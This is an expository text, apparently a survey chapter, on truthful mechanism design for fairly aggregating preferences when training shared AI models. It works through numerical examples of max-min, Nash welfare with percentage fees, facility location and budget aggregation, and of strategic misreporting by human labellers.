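Exact max-min is not implementable, and no deterministic truthful mechanism that allocates indivisible objects can guarantee the worst-off person any fixed positive fraction, such as a tenth, of the best achievable minimum. Mu'alem and Schapira (2018) prove this in *Setting Lower Bounds on Truthfulness*, and the result holds even with payments and with only two people and two objects.

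Their argument works as follows for a guarantee of one tenth, with the numbers slightly rounded.

| | Object A | Object B |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Person 2, first report | 4 | 1.1 |
| Person 2, second report | 0.1 | 0.005 |

After the first report, giving A to person 1 and B to person 2 yields a minimum of 1.1. The reverse yields 0.1, which is less than a tenth of that, and giving both objects to one person leaves the other with nothing. The mechanism must therefore give B to person 2.

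After the second report, the same allocation has a minimum of 0.005, while the reverse allocation gives each person 0.1. The mechanism must now give A to person 2. But person 2's preference for A over B has fallen from 2.9 to 0.095, so the switch violates weak monotonicity. Making the small numbers smaller rules out a guarantee of any fixed fraction, however small.

The theorem is about private objects, but the argument also works for a shared model with only two outcomes, which could be two behaviours. Suppose the first is worth 2 to person 1 and 1.1 to person 2, and the second is worth 0.1 to person 1 and 4 to person 2. If person 2's values then fall to 0.005 for the first and 0.1 for the second, the same contradiction follows.

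Putting rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 does not help. As in the earlier rescaling example, we can shrink all the numbers and add two behaviours, each worth 1 to a different person and 0 to the other. A mechanism with any guarantee must avoid both, because each gives one person 0, so it must still choose among the original behaviours.

A shared model can avoid the theorem without payments by using random dictatorship. If each of n people is equally likely to be drawn and values are never negative, each person gets on average at least 1/n of the most they could get from any policy. The worst-off person's average is therefore at least 1/n of the max-min optimum. The same guarantee holds for n groups if a group is drawn instead of a person. This may be acceptable for two or three groups, but the guarantee covers only averages, and any single draw may leave someone with nothing.

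### Limiting the largest cost

The results are better if the designer wants to minimise the largest cost that anyone bears. Mu'alem and Schapira show that VCG payments can guarantee a result within a factor of n of the optimum, where n is the number of people. The mechanism chooses the alternative with the lowest total cost. The largest individual cost under that alternative cannot exceed its total cost, which cannot exceed n times the largest individual cost under the optimal alternative.

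This argument relies on the fact that a low total cost limits what any one person bears. It doesn't extend to benefits, because the total benefit can be high even when someone gets nothing.

The factor of n can be reached. Suppose model x gives one of three groups a welfare loss of 2.9 and the others none, while model y gives each group a loss of 1. The total loss is 2.9 under x and 3 under y, so VCG selects x, and one group loses 2.9 times as much as it would under y.

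In 1999, Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen studied how to divide tasks among machines so that the last machine finishes as early as possible. Each machine's owner privately knows how long every task would take on it, and the owner's cost is the machine's total working time. VCG gives each task to the machine that reports the shortest time, which can overload a machine that is slightly faster than the others at everything. Nisan and Ronen asked whether any truthful procedure could do better, and conjectured that no deterministic one could guarantee a finishing time within a factor smaller than n of the best possible, where n is the number of machines.

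They could prove only that the factor must be at least 2, and by 2020 others had raised this lower bound to 3. George Christodoulou, Elias Koutsoupias and Annamária Kovács proved the conjecture in 2023, in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*. They consider cases in which a central machine could do any of n − 1 tasks, and each of the other machines could do a different one of them in about an hour. They show that for any truthful procedure with a bounded factor, one can choose the tasks and times so that the central machine gets all n − 1 tasks and needs about n − 1 hours for them. Adding a one-hour task that only the central machine can do brings its total to about n hours, although all the machines could have finished in about one.

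For many years, the best proven limit for randomised procedures was Mu'alem and Schapira's 2 − 1/n, which never exceeds 2, so randomising might still have almost solved the problem. *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026) proved the first limit that grows with n, for a large class of procedures that choose a deterministic truthful mechanism at random. *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026) and *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) then raised the limit to (n + 1)/2 for all randomised truthful procedures.

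| Kind of truthful procedure | No guarantee can be better than | Best known guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | n | n |
| Random, honesty optimal whatever the draw | (n + 1)/2 | about n/2 for large n |
| Random, honesty optimal on average over draws | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 5)/2 |
| Tasks can be split between machines | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 |

Both proofs of the new limit use a central machine surrounded by others. In Anastasiadis and colleagues' version, the central machine keeps almost half of the n − 1 shared tasks, which together with its own task take about (n + 1)/2 hours. According to Wang and colleagues, the difficulty is that a good scheduler would give a task to another machine once the central one was busy, but truthfulness limits how strongly the assignment of one task can depend on which other tasks are present.

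The best randomised procedure in the second row treats each task separately. It picks among the machines whose reported time is at most twice the shortest, with probabilities inversely proportional to the square of their reported times. Reporting a shorter time for a task never makes a machine less likely to get it, which is why suitable payments exist.

Mu'alem and Schapira prove that deterministic procedures cannot guarantee a factor below 1.2 even when honesty only has to be optimal on average over other people's costs.

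Prior information can help more. Anastasiadis and colleagues survey earlier work, including a truthful procedure that stays within a factor of 2 of the optimum when every task takes one of two possible times. Another procedure uses predictions of everyone's costs and achieves a constant factor if the predictions are accurate and a factor proportional to n if they are not.

### When one number describes each person's cost

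The exact optimum can be implemented if each machine has a single private cost per unit of work and the size of every task is public. Suppose two machines share 12 units of divisible work. If both report a cost of 1 per unit, each gets 6 units. If the second reports 3 instead, it gets 3 units and the first gets 9, so each has a total cost of 9. A machine that reports a higher cost gets less work, as the monotonicity condition requires.

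Mu'alem and Schapira prove this for a network in which each node has a private cost per packet it forwards, and the rule minimises the largest total cost of any node. If one node reports a higher cost per packet, only that node's total can change under the old routes. If that total does not become the largest, the old routes are as good as before and no other routes have improved, so the rule keeps the old routes, provided ties are broken suitably. If it does become the largest, the rule switches only to routes that give the node no more packets than before.

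Max-min has the opposite effect on benefits. Both rules help people who report being badly off, which for costs means giving less work to those who say they find it more burdensome. For benefits, as in the sharing example, it means giving more of the good to those who say they value it less.

A developer can sometimes choose between these two formulations. A group's *sacrifice* is the reward it would get from its favourite policy minus the reward it actually gets. The policy with the smallest total sacrifice also has the largest total reward, because the rewards groups would get from their favourite policies do not depend on which policy is chosen. VCG payments can therefore guarantee that no group's sacrifice is more than n times the smallest achievable maximum sacrifice.

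In the sharing example, where one number describes each group, payments can even implement the objective of minimizing the largest sacrifice exactly. If group 1 values its own style at 4 and group 2 values its own at 1, this objective uses group 1's style 80% of the time, while max-min uses it 20% of the time. Under this objective, a group's share rises with the value it reports, so payments can make truthful reporting optimal.

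This objective is easier to implement, but it is based on a different idea of fairness. If a group gets 0.1, and no policy could give it more, it has made no sacrifice, even if every other group gets 10. Max-min would count that group as the worst off. Developers who care most about groups that existing models serve badly would lose much of what they wanted from an egalitarian objective.

### Choosing a point on a line

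Payments are unnecessary when the alternatives lie on a line, such as how cautious a model should be, and each person's loss is the distance from their ideal point to the chosen one. The egalitarian optimum is the midpoint between the two most extreme ideals, but people can manipulate this rule. If three people's ideals are 0, 4 and 10, the midpoint is 5, and the third person can move it to 10 by claiming an ideal of 20.

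Choosing the lowest reported ideal is strategyproof. The person with that ideal already has what they want, and anyone else could only move the result further from their own ideal. The largest distance between anyone's ideal and the result is the full width of the range of ideals, which is twice the smallest achievable.

Ariel Procaccia and Moshe Tennenholtz showed that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee less than twice the optimum. To see why, suppose a rule could, and two people have ideals of 0 and 1. The rule must choose a point y strictly between them. Now suppose the second person's ideal is y instead of 1. To stay below twice the optimum, the rule must choose a point strictly between 0 and y. The second person can then get exactly y by claiming an ideal of 1, so the rule is not strategyproof.

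*Minimizing Inequity in Facility Location Games* (Guo and Zhou, 2026) extends the factor of 2 to groups. The objective is to minimise the largest group cost, where a group's cost is a fixed weight times either its members' total distance or the largest distance of any member. If the cost uses total distance and each weight is one divided by the group's size, a group's cost is its members' average distance.

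For total distances, they propose a rule called BALANCED. With these weights, it picks the leftmost point where the largest fraction that any group has at or to the left of it is at least as large as the largest fraction that any group has to its right.

Suppose a majority of six people have ideals of 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, and a minority of two have ideals of 8 and 10.

| Rule | Point chosen | Majority's average distance | Minority's average distance |
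|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all eight (lower middle value) | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| BALANCED | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Exact optimum | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

BALANCED gives the minority a better result than the median does, but a worse one than the optimum. If the rule chose the exact optimum, the person with an ideal of 10 could claim 20 and move the result from 5.5 to 8. Under BALANCED, this lie has no effect because the rule depends only on which side of a point each ideal falls. Claiming an ideal on the other side can only move the result further from 10.

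For the largest individual distance, Guo and Zhou's rule uses only the ideals of the group with the highest weight. It takes the median of those ideals and some extra points that the designer fixes in advance. The rule also stays within a factor of 2.

These guarantees rely on everyone losing the same amount per unit of distance. People can report only where their ideal is, so they cannot understate how much they benefit. If some people cared ten times as much as others and the designer did not know who they were, the rules would still be strategyproof but would no longer protect those who lose most.

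Guo and Zhou also assume that group membership is public. When MaxMin-RLHF infers groups from labels, an annotator may be able to change groups by answering differently. A rule that is strategyproof for fixed groups would need a way to establish group membership that doesn't depend on those labels.

The guarantees become weaker when a system offers several models and each person uses the one closest to their ideal. With two models, the best deterministic strategyproof rule places them at the lowest and highest reported ideals. If all groups have equal weight, the largest individual distance is still at most twice the optimum, but for total distances within groups the factor rises to n − 1, where n is the number of people. With three or more models, no deterministic strategyproof rule that treats people alike can guarantee any fixed factor.

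## The product of utilities: Nash welfare

Nash welfare is a compromise between the sum and the minimum. If one person's utility is zero, the whole product is zero, so the rule avoids leaving a small group with nothing. But large gains for everyone else can still outweigh a small loss for the worst-off group, which max-min never allows. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses Nash welfare as the main objective of *multi-party RLHF*, which trains one policy for several parties with different preferences.

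### One policy for several parties

A party is a person or group whose preferences the developer tracks across many prompts, so the developer knows which party each comparison came from. The method estimates a separate reward function for each party and then looks for the policy π that maximises

(V₁(π) × … × V_M(π))^(1/M),

where V_m(π) is party m's average reward and M is the number of parties.

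Zhong and colleagues use three answers to show why the parties' labels must stay separate. Half the population values A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. If the developer pools the comparisons, each answer wins half its comparisons with each of the others, so the reward model scores all three equally. With separate rewards, Nash welfare selects B, because its utilities multiply to 0.25 while those of A and C multiply to 0. The utilities sum to 1 for all three answers, so the utilitarian objective would not favor B either.

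Estimating a reward function for every party takes a lot of data. The method needs less because it assumes that all the parties' rewards depend on a few shared dimensions, so one party's labels also help estimate the others' rewards. To allow for the remaining error, it scores each policy by the lowest Nash welfare it would have under any rewards that fit the labels reasonably well. In a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, the method came closer to the best possible Nash welfare than pooling the labels or estimating each party separately. Pooling fell far short of the best possible welfare however much data there was.

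The same error bound holds for the sum and the minimum, so there is no statistical reason to prefer one objective. Zhong and colleagues prefer Nash welfare partly because it balances total welfare and equality, and partly because its choice of policy does not depend on the scale of anyone's rewards. If all of one party's rewards double, every policy's product also doubles, so the same policy still has the highest product. Within the family of objectives that runs from the sum to max-min, only Nash welfare has this property.

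Their analysis assumes that nobody labels strategically. They acknowledge that Kleine Buening and colleagues have since shown that labelers can manipulate rules of this kind.

### Scales and levels

Without payments, the easiest way to manipulate a sum of reported rewards is to multiply all of one's own by ten. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) makes this argument about systems that give priority to urgent requests. If priority depends on absolute urgency, users will exaggerate their urgency, so a system designed to get truthful reports should ignore scale. The paper favours Nash welfare partly for this reason.

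But a rule can ignore scale and still reward lying. In the original two-person table, person 1 values a and b at 1 and 3, person 2 values them at 3 and 2, and Nash welfare picks b because its product is 6 and a's is 3. If person 2 subtracts 1.6 from both values and reports 1.4 and 0.4, the products become 1.4 for a and 1.2 for b, so the rule picks a, which person 2 prefers. The lie works because the choice depends on the ratio between each person's values, and subtracting the same amount from both raises person 2's ratio from 1.5 to 3.5.

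When annotators only compare answers, the developer has to set the level of the rewards, as with max-min. Zhong and colleagues add the same constant to every reward, large enough to make them all positive, and note that different constants can lead to different policies. Suppose one policy is worth 1 and 6 to two parties, and another is worth 3 to each. The second has the higher product, 9 against 6. If the developer adds 5 to every value, the first has the higher product, 66 against 64. The larger the constant, the more closely the product's ranking follows the sum's, so a developer who picks a large constant to be safe loses much of what distinguishes Nash welfare from the sum.

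With a fixed constant, parties can also once again gain by exaggerating. Suppose the constant is 5, and each party's rewards for answers a and b are equally far from it, one above and one below.

| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Party 2, honest labels | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Party 2, exaggerated labels | 6.5 | 3.5 |

With honest labels, b wins by 27 to 22. In the standard comparison model, party 2's honest annotators choose a over b 73% of the time. If they instead chose a 95% of the time, the estimated rewards would be those in the last row, and a would win by 26 to 21. This lie triples the strength of party 2's reported preference, but the constant stays at 5, so party 2's rewards don't triple and scale invariance doesn't protect against the lie.

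Zhong and colleagues also mention the option of measuring each party's gain over a baseline, as in John Nash's theory of bargaining. The baseline could be the current model. Adding a constant to all of a party's values then has no effect, but a party can still tell a version of person 2's lie by claiming that the current model already serves it well, which lowers all its reported gains.

### Why ordinary payments cannot even approximate it

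Nash welfare fails weak monotonicity, so no ordinary payments can implement it exactly. Nor can they implement a rule that always achieves some fixed fraction of the best Nash welfare. *Fairness and Incentive Compatibility via Percentage Fees* (Dobzinski, Oren and Vondrák, 2026) shows this with an example of two people who divide two objects. One choice of numbers for the example follows.

| | Object a | Object b |
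|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 10 |
| Bob, first report | 10 | 1,000 |
| Bob, second report | 100,000 | 101,000 |

After Bob's first report, giving a to Alice and b to Bob yields a product of 1,000. The reverse yields 100, and giving both objects to one person yields 0. The geometric means of the first two are about 32 and 10, so a rule that guarantees at least a third of the best Nash welfare must give a to Alice and b to Bob.

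After Bob's second report, the same division gives a product of 101,000, while swapping the objects gives 1,000,000. The geometric means are about 318 and 1,000, so the rule must now give Bob a instead of b. But Bob now reports valuing b by 1,000 more than a, up from 990, so this change violates weak monotonicity. Giving Bob both objects would satisfy weak monotonicity but leave Alice with nothing.

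In the general version, Alice values the objects at 1 and x. Bob first values them at x and x³, and then at t and t + x³, where t is very large. Increasing x rules out guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the maximum Nash welfare, however small.

The argument also applies to a shared model that must choose between two behaviours, if each behaviour gives people the same values as one of these divisions. As with max-min, rescaling rewards to between 0 and 1 does not help.

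### Charging a percentage

Dobzinski and colleagues' remedy is to charge each person a percentage of what the chosen outcome is actually worth to them. Similarly, some lawyers take a share of a client's compensation, and some landlords take a share of a shop's sales.

If the rule picks x, person i keeps this fraction of their value:

(product of the others' values for x) ÷ (highest product of the others' values for any alternative).

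After the fee, person i keeps their own value for x times this fraction. The numerator then becomes the product of person i's true value for x and the others' reported values. Person i cannot affect the denominator, so they want the rule to maximise the numerator, which it does if they report honestly.

In the two-person table, the rule picks b. Person 2 values b at 2 and their favourite, a, at 3, so person 1 keeps 2/3 of their own value of 3, which is 2. Person 1 gets their favourite, so person 2 keeps their full value of 2. If person 2 lied to get a, they would keep only 1/3 of their value of 3, which is 1, because person 1 values a at 1 and b at 3.

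Percentages also resolve the earlier conflict, where person 1's values rose from (1, 3) to (10, 13) and Nash welfare switched from b to a.

| Person 1's values for a and b | Left after the fee if a wins | Left after the fee if b wins | Nash welfare picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 1 | 2 | b |
| (10, 13) | 10 | 8.67 | a |

Person 1 prefers the rule's choice in both cases. No fixed price could achieve this, because the charge for b has to grow with person 1's value for b. A one-third fee is 1 when b is worth 3 and 4.33 when b is worth 13.

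This works whenever all values are positive. It also works if some values are zero, provided the rule can choose an alternative worth zero to everyone when every product is zero. Nobody pays more than their value or receives money.

Maximizing the product of utilities can be computationally hard, even for simple private goods. Honesty remains optimal if the designer fixes a smaller set of alternatives before anyone reports and then picks the one with the highest product. A trainer could do this with a fixed list of candidate models.

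The rule maximises the product of people's values before subtracting fees. Dobzinski and colleagues defend this by arguing that people usually judge the fairness of a division by who gets what, without counting money. That defence is weaker for groups that would struggle to pay the fees.

### Roberts' theorem in logarithms

Dobzinski and colleagues show that percentage fees turn into ordinary prices when we take logarithms. If a person pays a fraction p of their value v, they want to maximise (1 − p)v. This is the same as maximising

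log v − log(1/(1 − p)),

which is an ordinary value minus an ordinary price. Every strategyproof rule with percentage fees therefore corresponds to a strategyproof rule with ordinary payments for people whose values are log v. In the example, person 1's one-third fee becomes a price of log 1.5. This is exactly the VCG payment in logarithms, because person 2 loses log 3 − log 2 when the rule picks b instead of a.

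If v can be any positive number, log v can be any number at all. Roberts' theorem then applies, so a rule that can choose at least three alternatives must maximise

β₁ log v₁(a) + … + βₙ log vₙ(a) + κ(a).

Exponentiating the sum turns it into a product, so the rule maximises v₁(a)^β₁ × … × vₙ(a)^βₙ, times a factor set by alternative a's fixed bonus. This is weighted Nash welfare, with the weights as exponents.

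The same step works for bounded rewards. If rewards can take any value strictly between 0.01 and 1, their logarithms also fill a bounded interval. Mishra and Sen's version of Roberts' theorem then implies that a strategyproof rule with percentage fees must maximise weighted Nash welfare, provided there are at least three alternatives and the rule treats them all alike.

Percentage fees cannot implement the sum of utilities, because weak monotonicity now applies to ratios instead of differences. Suppose person 1's values for a and b change from (1, 3) to (0.1, 0.9), while person 2's stay at (3, 2). The option with the larger sum switches from b to a (3.1 against 2.9), even though person 1's ratio in favour of b rises from 3 to 9. A designer who can use either kind of charge still has to choose the objective first, because each kind suits a different objective.

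The two kinds of charge implement the same rules in a simpler setting, where each person either wins or loses, values all winning outcomes equally and has a known positive value for losing. In both cases, the only requirement is that raising a person's reported value for winning never turns their win into a loss.

### Could a trainer verify realised value?

To charge these fees, a designer must learn each person's value for the chosen outcome, but not their values for the rejected ones. Dobzinski and colleagues suggest cases where this is feasible. A government that licenses an asset can check the holder's revenue on tax returns. A landowner can take a share of a tenant's crop without knowing its value. Managers can assess what a resource brings to each part of their own organisation.

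A trainer cannot simply base the fee on people's reported values. Person 1 could report (0.1, 0.3) instead of (1, 3). Because Nash welfare ignores scale, the rule would still pick b and the fee would still be one third of the reported value, but person 1 would pay 0.1 instead of 1.

Companies that earn money from a shared model are probably the best candidates. A group of retailers, for example, could pay a percentage of the sales made through a shared shopping assistant. But sales are an imperfect measure of value, because some customers would have bought anyway and companies have different costs. These errors change the level of a company's measured value, and Nash welfare depends on that level.

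A trainer would probably find it much harder to verify how much someone values a chatbot's tone or its answers about religion. A satisfaction survey is another self-report, so people can answer it strategically too. Usage is easier to observe, but people who know that using the model raises their bill have a reason to use it less. An advocacy group may also care mostly about how the model treats others, which the group's own usage and revenue don't measure.

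### Withholding part of a private good

When people divide private goods, a designer can withhold part of each person's share instead of charging money. *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012) introduced this idea, which inspired the percentage fees. Its *partial allocation* mechanism finds the division with the highest Nash welfare, then gives each person only a fraction of their share and discards the rest. Each person keeps the same fraction as under percentage fees: the product of the others' utilities in that division, divided by the highest product they could have reached without that person.

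Suppose two teams in a company share two computing clusters, which they can divide in any proportion.

| | All of cluster A | All of cluster B |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Team 2 | 1 | 3 |

Maximizing Nash welfare gives each team its favourite cluster, worth 3 to that team. But if team 1 claims to value A at 1 and B at 2, it gets all of A and a quarter of B, worth 3.25 by its true values.

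Under partial allocation, team 2 gets 3 when team 1 is honest and would get 4 if it were alone, so team 1 keeps 3/4 of its share, or 2.25. If team 1 lies, team 2 gets only 2.25, so team 1 keeps 56% of 3.25, or about 1.83. Honesty is now optimal, but a quarter of each cluster goes unused.

Cole and colleagues prove that everyone keeps at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the value the original Nash division gives them. Their proof uses *proportional fairness*, which means that if people switch from the Nash division to any other, their percentage gains and losses add up to zero or less. When one person leaves, that person loses 100%, so the others' percentage gains can add up to at most 100%. The product of the others' values grows most when their percentage gains are equal. With n people, the product grows by a factor of at most (1 + 1/(n − 1))^(n − 1), which is 2 for two people and 2.25 for three,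 and approaches e as n increases.

The worst case is a single good that everyone wants. With ten people, Nash welfare gives each person a tenth of the good whatever they report, so nobody can gain by lying, but partial allocation still discards 61% of it.

No truthful mechanism without payments can do much better in general. Cole and colleagues show that none can guarantee everyone more than three quarters of their Nash value when there are two people, or more than half when there are many. Better guarantees are possible when many people compete for each good, as in Czechoslovakia's privatisation in the early 1990s, when citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms. For such cases, Cole and colleagues propose a mechanism that gives each person part of only one good. If everyone has one unit of artificial money and every good's market price is at least 10 units, each person gets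 at least 10/11 of their Nash value.

A designer could also allocate everything and accept some lying. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (2023) reports that nobody can more than double their utility by misreporting under the Nash rule, and describes mechanisms between that rule and partial allocation. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) proves the same bound for dividing a budget among shared projects.

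Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta (2016), in *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents*, study equilibria of strategic reporting, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own report. If each person's value for a bundle is the sum of their values for the goods in it, Nash welfare in equilibrium, measured by people's true values, is at least half of the best possible. If people need goods in fixed proportions, the loss can grow with the number of people.

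The same paper also studies *Trading Post*, in which each person divides a budget of artificial money among the goods and gets a share of each good in proportion to what they spent on it. Equilibrium welfare is again at least half of the optimum when values add up across goods, but this guarantee also covers a much broader class of valuations. When people need goods in fixed proportions, equilibrium welfare is nearly optimal.

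### Rationing access to a shared model

A developer could ration access to a shared model, which has no individual shares to reduce. If a group should keep 75% of its value, the developer could answer 75% of the group's requests and refuse the rest. Cole and colleagues' proof of truthfulness still holds if each group's value is proportional to the number of answers it gets and groups care only about their own answers.

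If the model can mix behaviours freely, the 1/e guarantee carries over too, because when a group leaves, the others' percentage gains still add up to at most 100%. The guarantee does not hold if the model must choose a single behaviour. Suppose behaviour a is worth 1 to person 1 and 0.02 to person 2, while behaviour b is worth 0.01 to person 1 and 1 to person 2. Maximising Nash welfare selects a, and person 1 keeps only 2% of that behaviour's value.

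Even with mixing, rationing can be wasteful. If two groups each value only their own favourite behaviour, Nash welfare uses each behaviour half the time. Rationing then refuses half of each group's requests, which leaves each group with a quarter of its maximum value. Random dictatorship would give each group half of its maximum value without refusing any requests. Refusing some of minorities' requests would also be an odd choice for a developer who wants to serve them better.

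### Yes-or-no valuations

Nash welfare can be strategyproof without payments when people divide private goods and each good is worth either 1 or 0 to each person. A person's utility is then the number of goods they receive that they want. *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (Brandl, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) gives an example with eight goods, where person 1 wants goods 1 to 4 and person 2 wants goods 3 to 8. Nash welfare gives each of them four, although giving two to person 1 and six to person 2 would have the same total value and also leave neither envious.

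With general valuations, a person can look worse off by understating how much they like the goods they receive. Here they can understate a good's value only by saying they don't want it, and then they don't get it. Claiming to want a good they don't want doesn't help either, because it may use up part of their share.

The result depends on the rule handling ties carefully and discarding goods that nobody claims to want. If the rule had to give those goods to someone, a person could say they don't want a good that nobody else wanted either, and might still receive it on top of their normal share. Brandl and colleagues cite a proof that no version of Nash welfare is strategyproof if every good must go to someone.

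They also prove that any rule with five properties must maximise Nash welfare:

- Nobody envies another person's bundle once some single good is removed from it.
- Honesty is always optimal.
- Relabelling the goods doesn't change anyone's utility.
- The rule hands out exactly the goods that at least one person wants.
- If someone stops wanting a good they weren't going to receive, nothing changes.

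This is not an argument for Nash welfare over max-min, because with yes-or-no valuations the Nash rule is the same as *leximin*, which maximises the lowest utility, then the second lowest, and so on.

The result does not extend to a shared model. People who falsely deny wanting a good lose it, but they can falsely deny liking a behaviour and still benefit if the model adopts it for others. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) studies shared outcomes that each person either likes or dislikes. It finds that Nash welfare can reward lying even if the designer can stop people from benefiting from outcomes they claimed to dislike.

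### Lies that are easy to find

Many manipulations require detailed knowledge of what others will report. A manipulation is *obvious* if it improves a person's worst or best possible result, which people can work out from the rule alone. Psomas and Verma (2022), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations*, prove that every rule that maximises Nash welfare is obviously manipulable when people divide indivisible goods and value each bundle at the sum of the values of its goods.

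In their example, three people divide four goods, which person 1 values at 3.9, 3, 2 and 0.9. If person 1 reports honestly, their worst result is getting only the third good, worth 2. This happens, for instance, when person 2 wants only the second good and person 3 values the first and fourth at 2 and 1. If person 1 instead reports 2, 2, 1 and 1, the rule never gives them only the third good or only the fourth. They always get the first good, the second, or both of the last two, so their share is worth at least 2.9.

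Max-min is also obviously manipulable. Maximising the sum of utilities is not, provided that there are at least three people, each person's values add up to 1, and the rule breaks ties suitably. Psomas and Verma also mention earlier work showing that Borda count, the voting method that idealised RLHF resembles, is not obviously manipulable. In practice, people may therefore lie more under Nash welfare than under a rule they can manipulate only if they know a lot about the others.

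The same problem can occur in a shared model that mixes behaviours. Suppose you share a model with one other person, and you value behaviours a and b at 1 and 0.5. If you are honest and the other person wants only b, Nash welfare always chooses b, and you get 0.5. If you claim that b is worthless to you, Nash welfare must choose a at least half the time, whatever the other person reports, so you get at least 0.75.

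A developer can remove this incentive by setting the utility of each person's least favourite behaviour to zero. If someone else wants only a person's least favourite behaviour, no lie gets that person more than an equal share of their favourite behaviour's value, which honesty already guarantees. Someone who knows the others' reports can still gain by lying.

### Approximating Nash welfare in a shared model

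Random dictatorship's guarantee for the worst-off person extends to Nash welfare if a shared model can mix behaviours. Each of n people gets on average at least 1/n of their maximum utility, so the geometric mean of these averages is at least 1/n of the best possible. For two people this guarantees half, whereas no deterministic rule with ordinary payments can guarantee any fixed fraction.

When the alternatives lie on a line, a deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee half of the best Nash welfare for any number of people. *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* (2025) studies a line from 0 to 1, where a person's utility is 1 minus the distance from their ideal point to the chosen one. The rule, MIDORNEAREST, chooses 1/2 if people's ideal points lie on both sides of it, and otherwise the ideal point nearest to 1/2. Nobody is more than 1/2 from the chosen point, so everyone's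 utility is at least 1/2.

Suppose the line measures how cautious a model should be, and three people's ideals are 0, 0 and 1. The median is 0, which gives the third person zero utility and so makes Nash welfare zero. MIDORNEAREST chooses 1/2, for a Nash welfare of 0.5. The maximum possible is about 0.53, at 1/3.

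## Proportional shares from reported ideal mixtures

In earlier examples, people valued a mixture at the average of its parts, so each person's ideal model always followed their single favourite behaviour. But some people want a mixture for its own sake. One person might want 60% of a chatbot's answers about nuclear power to lead with the case for it and 40% with the case against. Suppose a developer asks everyone for their ideal mixture, combines the reports into one mixture and trains the model to follow it, without paying or charging anyone.

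Researchers study this problem as *budget aggregation*, in which residents propose how to divide a city's money among projects and a rule combines their proposals. If we interpret a model's answers as the budget and viewpoints as the projects, we assume that everyone accepts the same list of viewpoints, and that the developer can classify answers and train a model to give each viewpoint its target share.

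### Proposals for proportional models

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) presents the training approach mentioned at the start, which reproduces the population's split of opinion. The approach trains several reward models and gives each a weight. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that score the first answer higher equals the fraction of annotators who prefer it. Each reward model then produces its own policy. The system can show the policies' answers side by side, let the user choose a policy, or draw one at random according to the weights.

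A few reward models are enough to approximate the annotators' splits, because the number needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. On four preference datasets, sets of two to four reward models built from Llama-3-8B often matched these splits better than any single deterministic reward model could.

A set of reward models can match how annotators split on every pair of answers without ranking each answer first as often as the annotators do. Suppose half the annotators rank three answers a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. Every pair splits evenly, as it also does between two reward models that rank the answers b, a, c and c, a, b. Those two models are perfectly calibrated, yet one ranks b first, which no annotator does. Halpern and colleagues note that pairwise data alone cannot rule this out.

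*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) requires the probability of each group's preferred answer to be at least α times the group's share of the population. A group may still benefit from misreporting, but a second condition limits the probability it can get for its answer this way to γ₁ times its population share plus γ₂, where γ₁ and γ₂ add up to 1. If γ₁ is 0.8, a group with 10% of the population can raise the probability of its answer to at most 28%.

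### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

The obvious way to combine ideal mixtures is to average them, which lets each of n people allocate 1/n of the model's answers. But people can gain by exaggerating. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (de Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two people whose ideals are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). If both report honestly, the average is (0.75, 0.25), but the second person can get their ideal by reporting (0, 1).

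Pairwise calibration has the same weakness if annotators care about the overall mixture. When there are two answers and the policy is drawn at random, the model gives each answer in proportion to its votes. An annotator who wants both answers to appear equally often should therefore always vote for the rarer one.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to this incentive. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas, 2022) describes an experiment by Puppe and Rollmann that compared averaging with a median-based rule. Most participants moved their reports towards the extremes under averaging. Participants were often sincere under the median-based rule, although it was not fully strategyproof either.

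Under random dictatorship, nobody gains by lying if the developer draws one person and adopts that person's ideal mixture permanently. But if the developer draws a new person for every question, the model's overall mixture is again the average of the reported mixtures, and people who care about that mixture have the same reason to exaggerate.

Further results about incentives depend on how people compare mixtures that fall short of their ideal. People are usually assumed to prefer mixtures with a smaller *total distance* (or ℓ₁ distance) from their ideal, which is the sum of the absolute differences between each option's share and its ideal share. This distance ranges from 0 to 2, and half of it is the fraction of the mixture that would have to move between options to reach the ideal. For example, a person whose ideal is (0.8, 0.2, 0) is at a total distance of 0.4 from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), because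 a fifth of the mixture would have to move from the third option to the first.

With suitable tie-breaking, the rule that minimises the sum of everyone's total distances is strategyproof and *efficient*, meaning that no other mixture would be better for someone and worse for nobody. But it can give a bare majority everything. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 100 people who want only the first option and 99 who want only the second. Giving the first option everything leaves a summed distance of 198, while an even split leaves 199, so the 99 people get nothing. The same happens whenever k + 1 people want only one option and k want only the other.

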